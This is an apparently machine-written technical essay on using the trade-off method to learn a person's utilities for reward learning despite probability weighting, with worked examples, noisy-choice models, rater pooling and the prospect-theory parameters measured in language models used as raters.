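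Watching for longer doesn't necessarily reveal a bias. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a user who repeatedly chooses among options that either work or fail, and who sometimes misperceives the result. Suppose the user recognises 80 percent of successes and mistakes 10 percent of failures for successes. An option that works 70 percent of the time then seems to the user to work 59 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.59). An unbiased user whose option really works 59 percent of the time behaves exactly the same way, and Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of watching the users' choices can tell the two apart.

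An observer who can intervene may do better. Biechy and colleagues propose making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives it up, while a user with strong confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against an existing belief, keeps choosing it. The test doesn't work for every bias. For example, a user who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success sees a run of failures the same way an unbiased user does.

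Their proofs don't cover probability weighting, but a similar ambiguity arises when the probability never varies. In his choice between routes, Ben treats a 5 percent chance of a collision as an expected-utility maximiser would treat an 11 percent chance. A learner that can vary the probability can distinguish Ben from someone who follows expected utility and uses the stated probabilities. When the chance of a collision rises from 5 to 50 percent, that person accepts ten times the delay to avoid it, but Ben accepts only about four times the delay.

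## Could a reward learner use the trade-off method?

Trade-off questions would let a reward learner find Ben's utilities without modelling how he weights probabilities, such as a 5 percent chance of a collision. No published reward learner appears to have used them. The closest work comes from an older branch of AI research, in which a program questions a user and then makes a risky decision for them. A design for the raters who train today's systems has to be pieced together from its components, and nobody has tested one. Such a design would be worth building only where outcomes are uncertain.

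### Programs that question simulated users

Hines and Larson (2010), in *Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects*, showed why such a program must account for prospect theory. They implemented an existing program that asked standard gamble questions until it could guarantee that its chosen option was within 0.01 of the best one, on a utility scale from 0 to 1. When the simulated user followed prospect theory with the 1992 parameters, the guarantee failed in 31.5 percent of runs.

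Hines and Larson took the trade-off method as their model but changed the questions. A standard sequence sets its own spacing, so the program can't ask about an amount between two of its members, even if the decision depends on that amount. Their program first spends about 14 questions, on average, finding a probability p* that has half the weight of 1 − p*. For Ben this is about 0.24, and for someone who follows expected utility it is 1/3. If y and z are outcomes with known utilities, the program asks for the outcome v that makes

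(v, 1 − p*; y) ~ (z, p*; y).

The weight on z is half the weight on v, so v is halfway between y and z in utility. The program can choose which interval to split, and no question contains a sure outcome. After five of these questions, the option the program chose was typically about 0.01 worse than the best one.

In *Incremental Preference Elicitation for Decision Making Under Risk*, Perny, Viappiani and Boukhatem (2016) ran the trade-off method on a simulated user who weighted probabilities more strongly than Ben does. With gauge outcomes of 1,050 and 1,600, above the measured range of 0 to 1,000, the program obtained a sequence of six steps and fitted a smooth curve to it. Perny and colleagues thought the questions somewhat complex and the number of points hard to control, so they also proposed a procedure based on certainty equivalents, similar to Blavatskyy's halving. The two methods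 produced indistinguishable curves. But the simulated user had no loss aversion, so the sure amounts in the second procedure could not distort the answers.

The simulated users in both studies answered exactly as the theory predicts. Lazzati and Metelli measured the utilities of their 15 human participants with the standard gamble, asking, for example, what chance of €5,000 would be as good as €30 for sure. Those answers are subject to all the biases that the trade-off method avoids.

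### Something to adjust

The trade-off method requires an outcome that the analyst can adjust by small, measured amounts until the person is indifferent, and a chatbot's reply or a robot's path can't be adjusted that way.

Many tasks involve a graded attribute such as time or money. A delivery robot's designers could measure a standard sequence of delays. Only the measured outcomes have to be graded, so the gauge outcomes could be an intact parcel and a scratched one. To place other outcomes on the same scale, the learner could ask how long a delay would be as bad as a scratched parcel. Both outcomes are certain in this question, so probability weighting can't affect the answer. The approach fails for outcomes that no delay can match. Some raters would refuse to name a delay as bad as hitting a pedestrian, and a sequence long enough to reach a delay that bad would contain a lot of error.

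For replies, the learner could use a dense pool of ranked outcomes in place of a graded attribute. A language model can write a thousand replies to one prompt, and raters can rank them through ordinary comparisons. The learner then moves up and down the ranking as it would move a sum of money, which Wakker and Deneffe allow. Each answer would be off by up to half the gap between neighboring replies, and mistakes in the ranking would add to that error. Raters would also have to answer odd questions about an even chance that a customer receives one reply or another. The method might be most useful as a check on Bradley–Terry training, which already gives each reply a score. A few trade-off questions could test whether equal differences in score are equal differences in utility.

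With adaptive choices, raters don't have to name an amount. The learner offers two lotteries and adjusts the amount according to which one the rater picks, as the computer program did in the 2007 experiment near Paris. Five choices can narrow a $320 range to $10. The learner still needs a graded attribute or a ranked pool to move along, and real choices are noisy, so one early mistake can permanently exclude the right answer. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people facing the same risky choice twice choose the same way only about 75 to 85 percent of the time. At 80 percent, a person picks the option they prefer 89 percent of the time, so the chance of five correct choices in a row is only 55 percent. The chance is lower in a real search, because the choices get harder as the amounts approach indifference.

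### From indifference to noisy choices

A learner can avoid this problem by treating the noise as information, as Bradley–Terry training does. Suppose the rater chooses between A = (X, p; r) and B = (x, p; R), where X is better than x, R is better than r, and the measured outcomes X and x are always better than the gauge outcomes. Let s be the weight w(p). Under rank-dependent utility, the difference in value is

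V(A) − V(B) = s·[U(X) − U(x)] − (1 − s)·[U(R) − U(r)].

If choices follow the logistic model with consistency β, then

P(A ≻ B) = σ(a·[U(X) − U(x)] − b),

where a = β·s and b = β·(1 − s)·[U(R) − U(r)].

As long as p, R and r stay fixed, a and b are the same in every question. The unknown weight is then part of a scale factor and an intercept, which the learner estimates along with U, without having to separate s from β. They absorb any constant loss aversion in the same way.

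Three outcomes x, y and z, from worst to best, are enough to see how this works. Let L(y, x) be the log odds, ln[P/(1 − P)], that the rater picks the lottery with y over the one with x. Then

b = L(z, x) − L(y, x) − L(z, y)

and

[U(y) − U(x)] / [U(z) − U(x)] = [L(y, x) + b] / [L(z, x) + b].

Suppose an assistant sells second-hand goods for Ben and has to learn how he values money. Each item has a 50 percent chance of attracting a collector, and otherwise a dealer buys it. The assistant repeatedly asks Ben to choose between two ways of advertising. Ben has the square-root utility curve and gives the better outcome a weight of 0.42. His β is 2, so when one option is worth one unit of utility more than the other, he picks it 88 percent of the time.

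| First advertisement (collector, dealer) | Second advertisement (collector, dealer) | Ben picks the first | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $196, $9 | $100, $25 | 74% | 1.04 |
| $256, $9 | $196, $25 | 35% | −0.64 |
| $256, $9 | $100, $25 | 94% | 2.72 |

The intercept b is 2.72 − 1.04 + 0.64, or 2.32. On a scale from 0 for $100 to 1 for $256, the utility of $196 is (1.04 + 2.32)/(2.72 + 2.32), or 0.67. This is correct, since the square roots of the three amounts are 10, 14 and 16.

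A learner that assumes expected utility would get the same answer from these choices. It would take s to be 0.50 and overestimate the difference in utility between $9 and $25, but its utilities for the measured amounts would be right. Developers would have to change the questions rather than the learning algorithm. Chen and Liu, for example, estimate a person's utility curve and consistency together from choices between lotteries, without assuming a formula for the curve. Their model follows expected utility, so it would get Ben's utilities wrong if he answered ordinary lottery questions. Trade-off questions would avoid this error, as long as nobody used the model's estimates for the gauge outcomes.

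### When the fit goes wrong

The logistic version needs everything the original method needs, including a constant event and a constant ranking. It also needs β to stay the same across comparisons. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that it does, since it models choices as noisier or less noisy depending on how difficult the trade-offs are. Suppose Ben finds the last comparison in the table harder than the others, so his β there is only 1. He then picks the first advertisement 80 percent of the time instead of 94 percent, and the learner puts the utility of $196 at 0.86 instead of 0.67.

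A learner can guard against errors in its noise model by using the amounts at which a rater picks each option half the time. The two lotteries have equal value at those amounts, whatever β is and whether or not the noise is logistic. A habit of favoring the option on the left would shift these amounts, but a constant habit would shift each by the same amount of utility, so the steps would stay equal. The learner should also avoid setting X equal to x. The model predicts that Ben would then pick the plainly worse advertisement 9 percent of the time, but someone who notices that it is worse would hardly ever pick it.

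No choice of questions helps if the weights depend on the outcomes themselves. The appendix to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes weighted-linear utility, a theory that gives an outcome less weight the better it is. In its working example, an amount x has a relative weight of 1/(1 + x^(1/4)), which is multiplied by its probability. Someone with this weighting and a square-root utility would answer Ana's questions with $212, $430 and $841. The steps are worth 4.6, 6.2 and 8.3 units of utility, because each larger prize carries less weight and has to grow by more to make up for the dealer's lower price. The method treats the steps as equal, so it would record utilities of 0.33 and 0.67 for $212 and $430, when the true values are 0.24 and 0.56.

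### What a short sequence costs

Suppose the assistant measures Ben's sequence from $100 by finding, for each step, the amount at which he is equally likely to pick either advertisement. If it already knows roughly where that amount lies and how consistent Ben is (a), it can estimate the amount from n choices with a standard error of about 2/(a·√n) units of utility. With a = 0.84 and 20 choices, the standard error is 0.53, about a fifth of one of his steps.

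| | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct amount | $163 | $241 | $334 |
| Standard error after 20 choices per step | $14 | $23 | $34 |

The dollar errors grow because each amount includes the errors in earlier ones, and because the same error in utility is a larger error in dollars when the utility curve is flatter. On a scale from 0 to 1, the utilities of the two middle amounts have a standard error of about 0.05. Ben's certainty equivalent for an even chance of $400 was biased by 0.08, so with 60 choices the random error is smaller than the bias the method removes, but not much smaller. Halving the random error takes 240 choices.

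The assistant could instead fix all its questions in advance, as in the table of advertisements. With 20 choices for each of those three questions, the standard error for $196 is about 0.10, which is larger than in the chained version because the lopsided 94 percent question gives little information. But no question would depend on an earlier answer, so errors couldn't build up and Ben would gain nothing by exaggerating.

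Either way, the learner ends up with a few points on the utility curve and has to estimate the rest. Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian (2018), in *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions*, fit a flexible curve that shows how uncertain the utility is between the measured points. Their method works with points from any measurement method, whether based on expected utility or prospect theory. In simulations and on two sets of real answers, including those from the 2007 experiment near Paris, it had smaller errors than the usual alternatives.

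### The alternatives

A learner that fits prospect-theory parameters jointly with the reward, as Tung and colleagues did, can use any sufficiently varied lottery choices, including old ones, but it must assume the form of each function. Stott (2006) combined twenty proposed functions for value, probability weighting and choice into 256 versions of prospect theory and fitted them all to the same data. How well one function performed depended significantly on the others in the model. The best combination was a power function for value, a weighting function by Prelec and a logistic function for choice, which are the families Tung and colleagues chose. This gives their choice some support, but the reward learned from a rater who doesn't fit these functions will still be distorted.

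Joint fitting doesn't obviously need fewer choices either, since Glöckner and Pachur used 138 per person. Any method needs many choices when the reward has many features. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proves that learning a weighted sum of d features to within ε takes at least on the order of d·log(1/ε) comparisons, even with error-free answers. The trade-off method would need a separate sequence for each feature whose utility might be curved. At 60 choices each, the five features of Tung and colleagues' robot would take 300 choices per rater, plus more to link the scales.

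Typical published values require no extra choices, but they suit group averages better than single users. A sensible compromise might be to include a block of trade-off questions in the data for a joint fit of utility and weighting. Those questions would determine the utility curve whatever the shape of the weighting function, and the remaining choices would determine the weights.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* recommends against relying on hypothetical lottery questions when an AI system learns a user's attitude to risk. Such questions are complex and overload people, and the answers vary with the method and the context. Its preferred approach is to ask people how willing they are to take risks, from 0 to 10, and match them with a ready-made assistant. An assistant for someone who answers 0 or 1 would plan to reach the airport six hours before an international flight, while an assistant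 for someone who answers 9 or 10 would plan on one hour.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the trade-off method, whose purpose is to remove one main cause of the disagreement between methods. But the complaint about complexity applies even more strongly, because every question contains two lotteries. The 0-to-10 question can't replace the method, because its answer mixes the curvature of utility with probability weighting and loss aversion. That mixture is fine for an assistant that should imitate its user's caution, but a developer who wants to know what the user values, and to remove the biases, has to separate the three.

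### Pooling raters

Few raters will answer 60 questions about the value of a delay, so developers would want to combine many raters who answer a few each. This works if everyone has the same utility curve, even if their probability weights differ. The share of raters who pick A then depends only on the difference U(X) − U(x), so the amounts at which the group splits evenly are equally spaced in utility. Ana's steps are worth 2.00 units and Ben's 2.76, and a group of people like them would have equal steps of a size between the two. If the curves differ, the group's sequence might not match any rater's utility curve or the average curve.

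The alternative is to measure each rater separately and average the results. The raw estimates can't be averaged directly because the fit returns a·U rather than U, and a depends on both consistency and probability weighting. If Ana and Ben have the same β, her a is 1.00 and his is 0.84, so his values would count 16 percent less only because he underweights an even chance. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) addresses part of this problem by giving each participant a separate scale factor and rescaling the utilities before reporting them. Separate estimates are noisier than those from a model that pools information across participants.

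Rescaling fixes two outcomes at the same pair of utilities for everyone, and the choice of outcomes can decide the result. Suppose one assistant has to serve both Ana and Carl, and Carl values every dollar equally. The assistant can get $174 for sure or take an even chance of $256 or $100. Ana prefers the sure amount and Carl prefers the gamble.

| Both scales run from 0 to 1 between | Ana's gain from the sure amount | Carl's gain from the gamble | Better on average |
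|---|---|---|---|
| $100 and $256 | 0.032 | 0.026 | Sure amount |
| $0 and $100 | 0.019 | 0.040 | Gamble |

Their choices don't show which scale is right. To average utilities, the developer has to assume that the difference between the two chosen outcomes matters equally to everyone. Health researchers make the same assumption when they give death a utility of 0 and full health a utility of 1 for every respondent. This assumption is a judgement about fairness as much as about measurement, and the trade-off method doesn't make it any easier.

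### Language models as raters

Developers can also use a language model as the rater, which makes a long series of questions cheap. But corrections based on human averages may not suit the model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries from an experiment designed for people and sampled each choice 256 times. They fitted one curvature, one weighting and one loss aversion parameter (λ) to each model's choices. Two of the seven fits failed the study's standards for accuracy and explanatory power. Across all seven, λ ranged from 0.01 to 4.00.

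The table shows what these parameters would mean for the 2001 correction. It takes a stated probability of 0.80 in a standard gamble and computes the corrected utility, assuming that the sure outcome is the reference point:

| Source of the parameters | λ | γ | Corrected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1992 medians | 2.25 | 0.61 and 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
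| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.00 | 2.89 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 3.65 | 1.00 |

The human correction would lower the utility too far for all five models whose fits met the standards, and for GPT-5-Mini and Qwen2.5-7B it would move the utility in the wrong direction. When γ is well above 1, small probabilities get almost no weight, so the 20 percent chance of the bad outcome has little effect, even for GPT-5-Mini with its high λ.

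Newer work also finds little human-like loss aversion. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports values of λ between 0.88 and 1.59 for nine models. Prospect theory described the choices of eight of them better than the alternatives, partly because it captured their preference for sure amounts. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds a λ close to 1 in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Several models that answered without reasoning first gave unstable results, and some accepted gambles more readily as the possible loss grew, which suggests they had not understood the task.

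Small differences between these estimates may mean little. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses a simple measure in which a model accepts or rejects gambles with a gain of $6 and various losses. A model that accepts a loss of $4 but rejects $5 gets a λ of 1.35. If it also accepts $5 but rejects $6, its λ drops to 1.10, so a single answer makes up much of the difference between mild loss aversion and none.

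The parameters also depend on wording. Wang and colleagues replaced the numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely", after finding which number each model treated as equivalent to each phrase. For most models the curvature stayed fairly stable, but loss aversion and probability weighting shifted more. A correction fitted to a model's choices with numerical probabilities could therefore be wrong when the model reads a report that gives probabilities in words. Wang and colleagues also switched off reasoning or told the models not to calculate expected values, so the models might behave differently in normal use.

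The trade-off method has an advantage here, because it doesn't matter how strange a model's weights are as long as they stay constant. To keep them constant, a developer would use the same wording throughout a sequence. Wang and colleagues matched the phrases with numbers by looking for the probability at which a model chose each of two options half the time. A developer could use the same technique to find the steps of a standard sequence. With 256 choices per step, and answers as variable as Ben's, the standard error would be about 5 percent of a step.

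Constant weights are still an assumption, and the two poor fits suggest that some models may not have stable weights. The developer could test this assumption by measuring the sequence again with different gauge outcomes. If the two sequences agree, the developer knows how the model values the outcomes. Finding out whether the people it stands in for value them the same way would require those people's own answers.
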